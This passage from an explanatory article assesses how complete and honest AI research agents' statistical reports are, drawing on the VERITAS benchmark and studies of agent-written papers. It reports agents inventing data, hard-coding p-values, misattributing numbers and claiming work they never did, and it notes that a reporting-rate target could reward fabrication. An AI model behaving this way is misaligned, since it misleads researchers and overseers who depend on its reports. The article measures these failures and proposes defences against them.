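An agent that runs statcheck on its own draft can also make an error worse, because statcheck can't determine which of the mismatched numbers is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types "F(2,56) = 1.203, p < .001" when the F was really 12.03. The p-value is correct, but an agent that trusted the printed F would change it to 0.31. The result would then pass the check, but a highly significant finding would have become a null result. To avoid this, the agent has to check the numbers against the analysis software's output instead of editing the sentence until the flag disappears.

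Invented results are the hardest to catch, because software makes them consistent with no extra work. An agent could make up a d of 0.6 for two groups of 30, calculate t, the degrees of freedom and the p-value from it, and pass statcheck every time. GRIM might catch made-up averages, but it would miss averages calculated from made-up scores. If the school's file failed to load, an agent could generate 60 plausible whole-number scores to test its script, then report the result as real. Both averages would be possible, and every other number would follow correctly from the invented scores. As Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication*, consistency checks do not test whether a number came from the run that supposedly produced it. A reader needs the run's own files to check that.

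## How is the share of complete reports measured, and how high is it?

A reader can check a report's consistency only if it contains the necessary numbers, which AI systems sometimes leave out. Stoffl and colleagues counted how many runs of VERITAS and several simpler systems reported all four elements. The best version of VERITAS did so in 86.6% of its runs. Almost every run that finished produced a complete report, so the other 13.4% are mostly runs that failed or correctly stopped early.

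### The benchmark

Stoffl and colleagues wrote 64 hypotheses, half about the heart scans of 150 people and half about the brain scans of 501 people with tumors. The easiest, such as the hypothesis that taller people weigh more, need only the patients' records. Most of the others need measurements from the scans, and the five hardest need a statistical model with several variables. Another five can't be tested because the data lack something essential. For example, one is that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have higher blood pressure than healthy people, but the heart dataset has no blood pressure readings.

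Some of the hypotheses are false, so a system can't score well by always answering "yes". Several reverse a known finding, and a few are nonsense, such as the claim that men with glioblastoma are older than women with it. Stoffl and colleagues worked out the correct answers with their own analyses, which a domain expert checked.

VERITAS works in four phases: planning, outlining structures in the scans, statistical analysis and interpretation. One version used GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, with the smaller GPT-5 Mini in some roles. The other used openly available models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers.

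The five baselines each used a single model, either GPT-5.2 or the open GPT-OSS-20B. Every system attempted each hypothesis ten times, for 640 runs per version. The reporting rate is the number of complete reports divided by all 640 runs, including those that crashed.

| System | How it works | Reporting rate, GPT-5.2 | Reporting rate, small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | Reads summary statistics and gives a verdict without running code | Not scored | Not scored |
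| Prepared features | Writes one script to analyze a table of measurements | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| One-shot code | Writes one script for the whole analysis, from finding the patients to the test | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| Iterative code | Does the same, but can revise the script over up to three rounds | 70.5% | 53.6% |
| Structured pipeline | Follows VERITAS's instructions for each phase with a single model | 68.1% | 57.7% |
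| VERITAS | Divides the phases among several agents | 86.6% | 77.3% |

With GPT-5.2, VERITAS has the highest rate. With the small models it comes third, behind the two baselines that write a single script.

### Complete reports with wrong results

The reporting rate is a poor measure of the statistics' quality, so Stoffl and colleagues also published other measures, three of which appear in the next table. An unsupported "yes" is a "yes" verdict that the run's own statistics do not support. A run has invented data if its code generates mock or random values instead of using real measurements. The "hard-coded value" column comes from a text search of the code, and its meaning is less clear.

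The last column, a new calculation, divides the number of runs whose statistics led to the correct label (supported, refuted or underpowered) by the number of complete reports. This assumes that only a complete report could receive a correct label.

| System | Unsupported "yes" | Invented data | Hard-coded value | Correct labels per complete report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | | | | |
| Prepared features | 34.7% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 71% |
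| One-shot code | 45.4% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |
| Iterative code | 14.8% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 85% |
| Structured pipeline | 13.0% | 0.5% | 10.9% | 82% |
| VERITAS | 20.0% | 3.6% | 15.0% | 75% |
| **Small open models** | | | | |
| Prepared features | 44.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 65% |
| One-shot code | 65.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 44% |
| Iterative code | 25.6% | 0.2% | 12.2% | 80% |
| Structured pipeline | 3.8% | 0.9% | 17.2% | 88% |
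| VERITAS | 7.2% | 10.9% | 2.4% | 76% |

With GPT-5.2, one-shot code produced more complete reports than iterative code, but a much smaller share of them led to the correct label. Choosing between the two by reporting rate would have favored the one whose reports were more often wrong. VERITAS had the most correct labels overall with both sets of models, but its complete reports were less reliable than those of the iterative and structured baselines. It may have produced complete reports for harder hypotheses on which those baselines produced nothing.

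VERITAS's rate of invented data is more worrying. With small models it was 10.9%, at least twelve times that of any baseline using GPT-OSS-20B. Stoffl and colleagues argue that VERITAS scores worse on their code scans because it attempts the hardest analyses, which the baselines tend to cut short. The design may also have contributed, because it requires a full results file, and an agent that can't load the real measurements can still produce one by making them up.

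VERITAS's own checks caught many of these cases. They stopped about 52 small-model runs, or 8.8% of those that reached the statistics phase, because the code had generated data. A total of 145 small-model runs lacked a complete report, so about a third of the shortfall probably came from these checks working as intended. If VERITAS had let those runs continue, its reporting rate might have been as high as 85%.

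On the five hardest hypotheses, up to 92% of the baselines' verdicts were correct, even though they had no valid statistics. VERITAS's statistics led to the correct label in 16% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 30% with small models. For four of the five hypotheses, the GPT-5.2 version most often gave a correct "yes" verdict, but its statistics were most often labeled "invalid." Nearly all finished runs reported the four elements, so many of these reports were probably complete but unusable. These hypotheses account for only 50 of the 640 runs, so such failures have little effect on the reporting rate.

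### A measure of finishing

The counts and intervals from here on are new calculations from the published figures, unless the text names a source.

With GPT-5.2, 560 of VERITAS's 640 runs (87.5%) completed all four phases, and the reporting rate of 86.6% corresponds to 554 complete reports. With small models, 500 runs finished and 495 reports were complete. If every complete report came from a finished run, about 99% of finished runs reported everything in both versions. The nine-point gap in reporting rate is therefore due almost entirely to how often the runs finished.

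This follows from VERITAS's strict results file, which must contain all four elements and the type of effect size. An agent that omits the effect size has to fix the file, and if it never does, the run fails. Stoffl and colleagues acknowledge that the measure combines "execution reliability and output completeness in a single number", but they present it as a measure of auditability.

The requirement is useful because it makes reports complete, but it complicates the comparison with the baselines, for which the paper gives no completion rates. With GPT-5.2, VERITAS's agents also averaged 6.4 attempts in the statistics phase for the brain hypotheses, while the iterative baseline had at most three rounds. Part of VERITAS's lead over that baseline may come from the extra attempts rather than from dividing the work among agents.

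Fifty of the 640 runs concern the untestable hypotheses, where the right response is to stop. A system that stopped every time and reported perfectly otherwise would score only 590 out of 640, or 92.2%. VERITAS still gave a verdict in nine of these runs with GPT-5.2 and in 16 with small models, and some of those runs may have counted as complete reports. The rate on testable hypotheses is therefore a range:

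| Denominator | VERITAS, GPT-5.2 | VERITAS, small models |
|---|---|---|
| All 640 runs | 86.6% | 77.3% |
| 590 runs on testable hypotheses | 92% to 94% | 81% to 84% |
| Finished runs (560 and 500) | 99% | 99% |

The measure in the first row can also favor the wrong response to missing data. A system that tested the blood pressure hypothesis with body weight instead would raise its rate if it reported all four elements, while the same hypothesis would count against a system that correctly said the data were missing.

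The definition also doesn't cover tests that don't compare groups. In 13 of the hypotheses, the variable of interest is a quantity such as height or tumor volume, so there are no group sizes to report. If the 130 runs on these hypotheses could never count as complete, the highest possible rate would be 79.7%. VERITAS reached 86.6% with GPT-5.2, so the scoring program must accept something other than group sizes for at least some of these runs, perhaps the total number of patients.

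### Two contradictions in the paper

Whether VERITAS leads among the small models depends on what the one-shot baseline was given, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of this. Its description of the setup says the baseline received only the hypothesis and instructions for accessing the data, and had to find the patients, load the outlines and calculate the measurements itself. Its discussion of the results says the baseline worked from measurements prepared in advance, and excludes it from the comparison of systems that handle raw data.

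VERITAS leads the systems that use raw data with GPT-5.2 whether the discussion or the setup description is right, but with small models it leads only if the discussion is right. The setup description is more likely to be correct, because it is more detailed and other parts of the paper agree with it. In that case, one-shot code beats VERITAS among small models by 82.3% to 77.3%.

The paper also describes its "literal *p*-value" check, the source of the "hard-coded value" column, in two different ways. In the formal definition, the check searches for the significance threshold of 0.05 written into the code. Finding it would usually be harmless, because a script that computes a *p*-value still has to compare it with a threshold. According to the discussion, the models typed in *p*-values instead of computing them, which would be fabrication. VERITAS's 15.0% with GPT-5.2 could therefore reflect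 harmless code or fabrication. Stoffl and colleagues have released their evaluation code, so a reader could check which pattern the search matches.

### How to count complete reports

Other researchers could measure reporting rates while avoiding most of these problems. They would first need to define a run, which should start when the system receives the question and end when it delivers a report, stops or crashes. Revisions belong to the same run, but a restart should count as a new one. In the repeated tests of the MGMT survival hypothesis, 68 of 100 small-model runs succeeded. An evaluator who restarted each failed run once without reporting it could have raised the success rate to about 90%.

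The evaluators should also choose the denominator before they see any results. The best choice is the number of runs on testable questions, because this counts crashes as failures without penalizing a system for correctly stopping on an untestable question. They can then separately report the share of untestable questions on which the system stopped.

Next, they need a written rule for each element. Suppose the school's report contains this sentence: "A t-test on 60 pupils found a significant difference (p < 0.05)." It names the test but not the version, gives a total instead of two group sizes, gives only a limit for the p-value, and omits the effect size. A lenient scorer might credit three elements, while a strict one might credit none. The strict rule is more useful because a reader could not recompute anything from that sentence. They also need a rule for what replaces group sizes in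 a correlation or a regression.

#### Detecting each element

The most reliable way to detect an element is to have the system save it in a labeled field. A program can then check that the field exists and that its value is possible, as VERITAS does when it requires the p-value to be between 0 and 1. But a number in a results file may never reach the reader. VERITAS's required verdict summary includes the test, group sizes, effect size and p-value, but has no field for the type of effect size, so a reader who sees only that summary could mistake one measure for another.

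If there is no results file, a program can search the text for patterns, as statcheck does, but any result it fails to recognize will look like an omission. If it recognized each of four elements 90% of the time, and its misses were independent, a system that always reported all four would appear to do so only 66% of the time. A simple search can also count text that isn't a result, such as the p-value in "we considered p < 0.05 significant".

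A language model can read any format, but its mistakes can favor one system over another. It might agree with human scorers on 95% of reports and make all its errors in the same direction. Arawjo warns against running statistical tests on a model's raw scores, even when it agrees well with people. In the simulations behind evalstats, many measures of agreement on numerical scores were near-perfect when the risk of a false positive was highest.

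People can correct the model's total by scoring a random sample of the reports. Suppose a model classifies 90% of 640 reports as complete. People read 60 of them and find 51 complete, while the model classified 55 of the same 60 as complete. The model overcounted by 4 in 60, or 6.7 percentage points, so the corrected rate is about 83%. This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference, which evalstats applies to common statistical tests. The program requires at least 15 human scores to make the correction.

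#### Which rates to publish

A system's builders can see what to fix from the rate for each element, but not from the share of complete reports alone. That share can't be calculated from the separate rates. If each of the four elements appeared in 95% of reports, the share with all four could be from 80% to 95%, depending on whether the omissions fell in different reports or the same ones.

It would also help to publish the rate among finished runs, which separates omitted numbers from crashes, and the rate among "yes" verdicts, since people are most likely to act on those. Stoffl and colleagues report something close to the second rate, which they call "hallucinated significance": the share of "yes" verdicts with a p-value of at least 0.05 or no p-value. It was 11.7% for the prepared-features baseline with GPT-5.2. But this measure combines missing p-values with misread results, and a reader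 can catch only the misreadings from the report.

### How precise is 86.6%?

Stoffl and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for their reporting rates. This omission is common in AI research. Arawjo cites a review that found that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

The 640 runs are not independent, because the ten runs on each hypothesis share the same data, wording and obstacles. If one run fails, the other nine are more likely to fail too. A 95% interval that treats the runs as independent, about 83.9% to 89.2% around the observed 86.6%, is therefore too narrow. If all ten runs on a hypothesis always had the same outcome, the 640 runs would provide only as much information as 64 independent runs.

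Survey statisticians handle this with a design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. For ten runs per hypothesis,

design effect = 1 + 9ρ

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same hypothesis. It is 0 if the hypothesis makes no difference and 1 if it determines the outcome completely. Dividing 640 by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

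| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval around 86.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 640 | 83.9% to 89.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 229 | 82.1% to 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 116 | 80.4% to 92.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 78.2% to 94.9% |

The paper does not report ρ, but 0.5 is a reasonable guess. The untestable hypotheses alone would put ρ between 0.34 and 0.55, because their runs rarely or never produce a complete report, while most runs of the other hypotheses do. Success rates also differ among the testable hypotheses. In the repeated tests with small models, 95 of 100 runs succeeded for the simple heart comparison, but only 68 for the survival analysis.

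The wider intervals are for readers who want to know how VERITAS would do on new hypotheses of the same kind. Even these may be too narrow, because the 64 hypotheses overlap. Ten pairs test the same question in opposite directions, such as whether patients with dilated cardiomyopathy pump out a smaller or a larger share of their blood than healthy people. Readers who only want to know how VERITAS would do if it repeated the same 64 hypotheses can ignore the differences between them. With a ρ of 0.5, the interval for those readers would be about 84.7% to 88.4%, narrower than the one that assumes independence. Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether their results are clustered and how that affects the interpretation, which would clarify which of these intervals a paper is reporting.

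Clustering also affects comparisons between systems. With GPT-5.2, VERITAS leads the prepared-features baseline by 3.8 percentage points. Even if all the runs were independent, the interval for that difference would run from about -0.2 to 7.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Both systems attempted the same hypotheses, so a better analysis would subtract one system's rate from the other's for each hypothesis, then calculate an interval from the 64 differences. The paper does not include the rates for each hypothesis, but Stoffl and colleagues say they have released the raw files from every run.

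### Other measurements

No other study seems to have published the share of AI-run hypothesis tests whose reports include a fixed list of elements. The closest is *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), in which agents carried out 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited each run's full transcript and final report. One of its scores, from 0 to 10, covers whether the report includes the quantity of interest, a 95% interval, the p-value, the number of cases and details of the model.

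Bertran and colleagues do not publish averages for that score, only that 67% of runs passed the whole audit, which also covered whether the methods were suitable and the results real. The pass rate fell from 77% with neutral instructions to 43% with the instructions that pushed agents hardest to find support for the hypothesis. If reporting rates are as sensitive to instructions, a published rate is hard to interpret without the prompt.

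*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) examined individual elements in 30 reports about racial disparities in California prison sentences. Ordinary software calculated the statistics, and GPT-5-mini wrote them up. People trained in statistics then scored the reports from 0 to 1, and so did GPT-5-mini.

| What the report should explain | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
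| The p-value | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Confidence intervals | 0.80 | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Sample sizes | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.49 to 0.50 |
| Limitations of the data | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Komarla found that the reports often gave the group counts but scored low on sample size because they did not explain how small or unbalanced groups affected the reliability of the result. A lawyer may need that explanation, but a reader who wants to recompute the p-value needs only the counts, and VERITAS's reporting rate covers only the counts. The disagreement over limitations shows why a model judge's scores should be compared with people's, although 30 reports are too few to say much about such judges in general.

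Zhu and colleagues also used a model judge, which scored reports on 30 open-ended statistical problems. They averaged scores for four qualities, and completeness was only part of one of them, so readers cannot tell from the scores how many reports left something out.

None of these studies compares completeness with that of human reports, but *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of software bug reports, does. It checked reports for seven kinds of information and rated 50.7% of those involving AI as high quality, compared with 33.8% of the others. About a quarter of the AI-involved reports still lacked the steps needed to reproduce the bug or a description of what should have happened. Statistical reports may not follow the same pattern, but a reporting rate of 80% could be better than what people manage.

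### If builders optimize for the rate

A system's builders could raise its reporting rate on finished runs to 100% in an afternoon by requiring the four fields and rejecting any file without them. This would help readers, but the rate would no longer distinguish good systems from bad ones.

Training a model to maximize the rate would be riskier. An agent that can't get a survival model to run could earn full credit by switching to a simpler test that doesn't answer the question, or by filling the fields with made-up numbers. An agent would also lose credit for stopping when a hypothesis is untestable. Most existing benchmarks for data-analysis agents would not catch an unsuitable test. According to Miao and colleagues, who built P-Bench, these benchmarks usually check whether the code runs and the final answer matches, but not whether the statistical method is valid for the data.

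Longer reports may have an advantage when a model judge awards the credit. *RubricAtlas* (2026), a study of agents that search the web and write long reports, found that longer reports scored clearly higher for completeness, even after controlling for the number of pages the agent had read. Longer reports may contain more of what the judge gives credit for, so the study does not establish that length itself raises the score. Checking for the four elements with a program that reads labeled fields avoids this possible bias.

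A safer target would give credit only if the four elements are present, agree with one another and come from a test that suits the question. The first two conditions are easy to check automatically for simple tests. Checking the third requires a reference analysis, which exists for a benchmark but not for a new question.

A system that satisfied all of this could still mislead its readers. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran the first draft of every paper the agents wrote and reproduced the reported numbers. Verifiability scored 5 in every run, but four of the five drafts needed major revision, mostly because of how they interpreted their results. One agent had planned a comparison with scrambled data and written a rule for qualifying its main claim. The scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data, but the agent presented the claim in the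 abstract without applying the rule.

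## Do the reported numbers come from the analysis they describe?

Suppose the school also gave its 60 pupils an arithmetic test, and the agent analyzed both sets of scores. If the agent copied the arithmetic result into the paragraph about reading, the group sizes, t, d and p-value would still agree with one another, and statcheck would find nothing wrong. This error is misattribution, in which a report presents a number from one analysis as the result of another. Fabrication is reporting a number that no analysis produced. Researchers have only recently begun to count these errors, because counting them requires the complete files behind a report as well as the report.

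### Papers that do not match the work

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers on subjects from quantum computing to plasma physics. Ten scientists proposed the research questions and listed the conditions a follow-up had to meet. Each agent received the original paper, code and data, and submitted a new paper with its own code and logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models behind the agents, then judged each of the 135 submissions four times.

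No submission met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covers whether the paper honestly describes the work. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 a reported number contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results. One failed item was enough to fail a submission, so the number of failed submissions doesn't show how many errors each paper contained.

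Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed all 540 judgments to see which items had failed. Items that compared the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, those that traced numbers to recorded results 38%, and those on hard-coded values 1%. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeats of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

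Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand with the agent's files to find out where the wrong numbers came from. Forty-five were settings or other numbers that were not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable, meaning the files contained that value for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files only as the result of a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source in the files.

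Misattribution therefore accounts for 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers. Its share is 81% after correcting for how the researchers drew the sample. The table gives some of their examples.

| What the paper reported | What the number was in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation from a different test |
| An accuracy measure of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the older method it was meant to beat |
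| An average over three repeats | The result of one repeat |
| A cost 1.57 times as high | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A setting |

The six numbers without a source are not necessarily fabricated. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent seems to have calculated others while writing and never saved them.

Two of the researchers did the labeling, so it was not fully independent, but they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labeled. A bigger limitation is that the sample left out whole numbers, so it could not include the false "ten repeats" and "400 rounds" or any group size, which is one of the four elements. The finding that most wrong numbers are real ones in the wrong place is therefore compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that half of the papers claimed work that never happened.

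### Why searching the files fails

The obvious check is to search the agent's files for each reported number. This search accepted 95% of the unsupported numbers in the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues used to develop their methods, and 87% in the papers they held back for a final test.

The search can't catch a misattributed number, because that number is in the files. An invented number will often pass too, because a run can leave thousands of numbers in its files. If the files held 2,000 numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a made-up number with three decimals would have about an 86% chance of matching at least one of them. When the researchers tested this by slightly changing the last digits of real reported numbers, 88% of the resulting wrong numbers still matched a number in the files.

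### A checker that compares labels

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also tests whether the matching number has the right label. It uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time.

The program first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, it collects the row label, column header and caption. It then collects the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, along with their labels and file names. It ignores the agent's code, notes and draft text, because the presence of a number the agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also ignores long lists of raw data.

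Next, the program finds every entry in the files that rounds to the reported number, and scores how well the words match:

score = shared words / √(words around the claim × distinct words in both)

Suppose the school's report lists an effect size of 0.60 in the "Reading" row of a table. The claim's words are "reading," "effect" and "size." If the matching entry has the words "reading," "results," "effect" and "size," the two share three words and have four distinct words in all. The score is 3 / √(3 × 4), or 0.87, which is above the minimum of 0.12.

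The last step guards against coincidental matches. The program repeats the search for up to ten decoys, which are wrong numbers close to the reported one. For 0.60, the decoys are 0.50, 0.52 and so on up to 0.70, skipping 0.60. The program certifies the reported number only if that number scores higher than every decoy. If the agent had run dozens of similar tests, some decoys would probably also match an entry labeled "effect size", and the program would not certify the number.

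The researchers fixed the 0.12 threshold and the decoy rule before they labeled any numbers. Choosing the values that worked best on the labeled numbers would have made the checker look more accurate than it would be on new papers. They made one change later, after noticing that the program counted copies of the agent's own paper as evidence.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labeled numbers, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. In the held-back papers, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. The researchers included extra certified numbers in the sample to measure this accuracy, so certified numbers are more common there than in the papers as a whole, where the checker certifies only about 23% of results.

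The threshold is low enough to let some misattributions through. If the 0.60 in the reading row came from the arithmetic test, the matching entry would have the words "arithmetic," "results," "effect" and "size." Its score would be 2 / √(3 × 5), or 0.52, well above 0.12. The checker works best when the wrong source has a very different label, such as a timer or a setting, but two outcomes from the same study may have nearly identical labels.

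### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

The checker did not certify 126 of the labeled numbers, but 80 of them were traceable. A reader who treated "not certified" as "false" would have rejected those 80 along with the 46 unsupported ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of these misses. In 13 cases the program found the correct entry but scored it slightly too low, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and its other words weakened the match. This could be common in statistical reports, where one sentence often contains t, d and p. In 18 cases a different entry scored higher than the correct one, and in 6 a decoy matched equally well.

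A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number has the right source, but a missing certificate is only a reason to check the source. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a display that follows the same principle. The language model links each number to a structured record, and the program that displays the text checks the number against that record under a stated rule, such as exact equality or correct rounding. The program marks the numbers that pass and treats all others as unverified.

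### A language model as the checker

A language model can recognize a match even when the words differ, so it might find more of the traceable numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage and the three best-matching entries from the files, the same material the human labelers had seen. The table covers the 129 labeled numbers that they had not used to tune any method.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted, of 94 | Unsupported numbers accepted, of 35 |
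|---|---|---|
| Searching for the value | 94 | 33 |
| Checker | 51 | 6 |
| Language model | 91 | 11 |
| Checker and language model agree | 51 | 1 |

The language model found nearly all the traceable numbers. Across all 211 numbers, however, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed.

The two methods work best together. The checker certified 57 numbers as traceable, six of them wrongly. Requiring the language model to agree removed five of those errors without losing a traceable number. For numbers the checker can't certify, the researchers suggest using the language model to decide which ones people should look at first. Its "traceable" verdicts on those numbers were right 80% of the time.

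### Comparing agents and judges

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in papers by GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% in papers by the other seven agents. They argue that this gap reflects how traceable the numbers are. Among the labeled numbers, the checker certified about half of the traceable ones both for Sol and for the other agents.

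That argument is weak. About 40% of the labeled numbers came from those the checker had already certified, so the sampling made similar shares likely for every agent. If the checker had found only half of Sol's traceable numbers, it could hardly have certified 63% of all Sol's numbers. Part of the gap may reflect how clearly each agent labels its files.

The benchmark's judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge had only two or three items per paper on whether numbers were traceable, so the researchers hypothesize that it looked mainly at headline results that Opus 5.5 got right.

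They also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same criteria, to test how much the results depend on the judge. It passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest problems in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by open-weight models, with Anthropic's in between. Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers this could be chance. Nobody has established which judge grades more like a human expert, so the figure of 114 failures in 135 is specific to one judge.

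### Fixing the claims before writing

A finished report is hard to check partly because the language model that wrote it also chose which numbers to include and what to call them. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, claim-locked reporting, that takes those choices away from the model. Ordinary code fixes the source, numbers, direction and strength of each claim before the model writes anything.

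The method starts from results an analysis has already produced. A claim builder turns them into a ledger of claims, and creates a claim only if every part of it points to a saved result. A risk auditor then compares each claim with a list of known problems, such as a difference that might disappear after adjustment. For each flagged claim, a policy controller can weaken the permitted wording or remove the claim, but it can never strengthen the wording. Finally, a program prints the numbers and directions from the ledger, and the language model writes only the sentences that connect them.

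Fan and colleagues' main example compares brain scans of 248 people with obesity and 180 people of normal weight. The analysis tested every pair of 246 brain regions, or 30,135 possible connections, and found that 10,041 differed significantly between the groups. When it also adjusted for body mass index (BMI), only 8 remained significant. This drop is expected because the researchers had used BMI to define the groups. But a report that gave only the 10,041 would suggest an effect of obesity separate from BMI. The ledger prevents this by putting both numbers in the same claim.

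| Part of the claim | What the ledger contains |
|---|---|
| Source | The results before and after adjustment for BMI |
| Numbers | 10,041 connections, then 8, a drop of 99.9% |
| Direction | The difference disappears after adjustment |
| Risk | Circular, because BMI defines the groups |
| Permitted strength | Cautious |
| Forbidden phrases | "Independent obesity effect" and "obesity-specific mechanism" |

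Fan and colleagues compared this method with free writing and with a template in which the language model chose the numbers and a program printed them. They tested all three on brain-scan reports and short summaries of clinical trials. To measure stability, they produced several reports from the same results and calculated the share of all the numbers that the reports had in common.

| | Free writing | Template | Claim-locked |
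|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in common, brain reports | 32.3% | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Numbers in common, trial summaries | 74.7% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Overstated sentences per brain report | 2.95 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| Trial summaries with an unsupported statistic | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Trial summaries that reversed the result, where the direction was clear | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0% |

A program that prints from a fixed ledger is bound to repeat its numbers, so the 98.5% is not very informative alone. In another tested version, the model received the ledger but wrote the numbers itself, and its brain reports shared 85.0% of their numbers. Most of the improvement over the template therefore came from deciding in advance what to report. Printing the numbers automatically raised the shared portion to 98.0%. The risk auditor and policy controller mainly reduced overstatement.

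It is also unsurprising that no results were reversed, because the ledger already contained the correct direction and the program only had to print it. That is a good reason to use such a program, but we learn little from it about how the method would handle a result whose direction was uncertain. The trial summaries covered only significant increases and decreases. For a nonsignificant result, Fan and colleagues say that the ledger would need a separate neutral state that rules out any wording implying that the treatment works.

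Standard measures of accuracy can miss a reversed result. FActScore measures how much of a text its source supports. A freely written summary that turned a decrease into an increase still received a perfect 1.00, because its numbers appeared in the source. Claim-locked summaries, meanwhile, had the lowest average score of all the methods. As with a search for the value, the score can be high because a number appears in the source, even if the summary misstates what that number describes.

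In the school's case, the ledger would tie the group sizes, d and p-value to the saved reading result, so the model could not swap in the arithmetic numbers while writing. But if the code that filled the ledger had opened the arithmetic file by mistake, every version of the report would contain the same error. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that errors made before the ledger is filled carry over into the report.

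With one of the models tested, a claim-locked brain report took a median of 77 seconds to write, compared with 112 for free writing and 124 for the template, and used fewer tokens than either. But someone has to define the types of claim and the list of risks for each field.

### Running the analysis twice

A system can also repeat the stated analysis and compare the new numbers with those in the report. If the paragraph on reading scores contained the arithmetic results, rerunning the test on the reading scores would give a different t statistic. Eigner and colleagues' tool, which runs one plan in both Python and R, adds safeguards so that the agent can't adjust the analysis after seeing a result.

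The agent writes and freezes the Python and R code before running either. Both programs check that they have the same data by comparing the number of rows, the column names and a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Fourteen published rules settle anything the plan leaves open. For example, tests are two-sided, and the tool uses Welch's test if the plan does not mention the groups' spreads. If the plan does not specify a kind of test, the tool runs and reports both an ordinary test and a rank-based one. If either language is unavailable, the tool stops instead of looking for a workaround.

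This comparison would reveal the two versions of the standard deviation that probably appeared in the VERITAS heart runs, because R and NumPy use different defaults. It would not show whether the kick-scooter test needed Yates' correction, because R and Python both apply it by default.

The same AI model also writes both scripts, so if it misreads the plan, both can contain the same mistake. To look for such mistakes, Eigner and colleagues propose changing one item at a time and running the check again. If someone deleted five pupils from the school's file and the p-value stayed exactly the same, the script probably never used their data.

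There is no evidence yet of how well this works in practice. Eigner and colleagues describe the statistical tool but do not evaluate it. Their only example run applied a similar tool for mathematics to two short claims.

### An audit trail for each claim

An agent's log may contain every command it ran without showing which command supports a particular sentence. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose saving each claim as a separate record. In their example, an agent reports a 4.2-point improvement in accuracy, but the experiment log shows a smaller one. The claim's record would contain the sentence, a link to the log, and the exact row and value the sentence relies on. A checking program would compare the reported value with the logged one and add a record that marks the claim as unsupported.

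The system only adds records, so a later correction does not erase the original claim. A reviewer could retrieve every claim in the final draft that failed its check or has no evidence, instead of reading thousands of log entries. Yin and colleagues propose this design but do not test it, and they warn that such a record is "not a guarantee of truth."

Some evidence comes from XCIENTIST, an AI research system that keeps links between sources, designs, code and results. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* compares its records with those of three other systems on three research tasks. The paper's audit checked whether each claim matched the cited literature, the code that ran or the experimental results. For XCIENTIST, 3 of 362 checks found a mismatch and 26 (7.2%) were inconclusive. For the other systems combined, 14 of 344 checks found a mismatch and 172 (50%) were inconclusive.

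XCIENTIST's main advantage was therefore that people could check its claims. The comparison is limited because XCIENTIST's developers ran the audit and each system had made different claims. When GPT-6 Astra searched for more evidence on all 198 undecided cases, it found support for 135 and mismatches in 35. Most of the undecided claims were therefore sound, as were most of the numbers the checker had not certified.

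An audit trail also needs evidence that does not depend on the agent's own conclusions. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain run by six AI agents, put an error into one step, and asked another model to find it. In one set of tests, this auditor read the agents' reports, which could name a suspected step. When no agent had suspected the right step, the auditor found the error only 4.1% of the time, but 60.3% of the time when it had the original documents. Deleting only the line that named a suspected step raised the success rate from 4.1% to 45.2%. When an agent had suspected the right step, the same deletion lowered the success rate from 70.5% to 55.7%.

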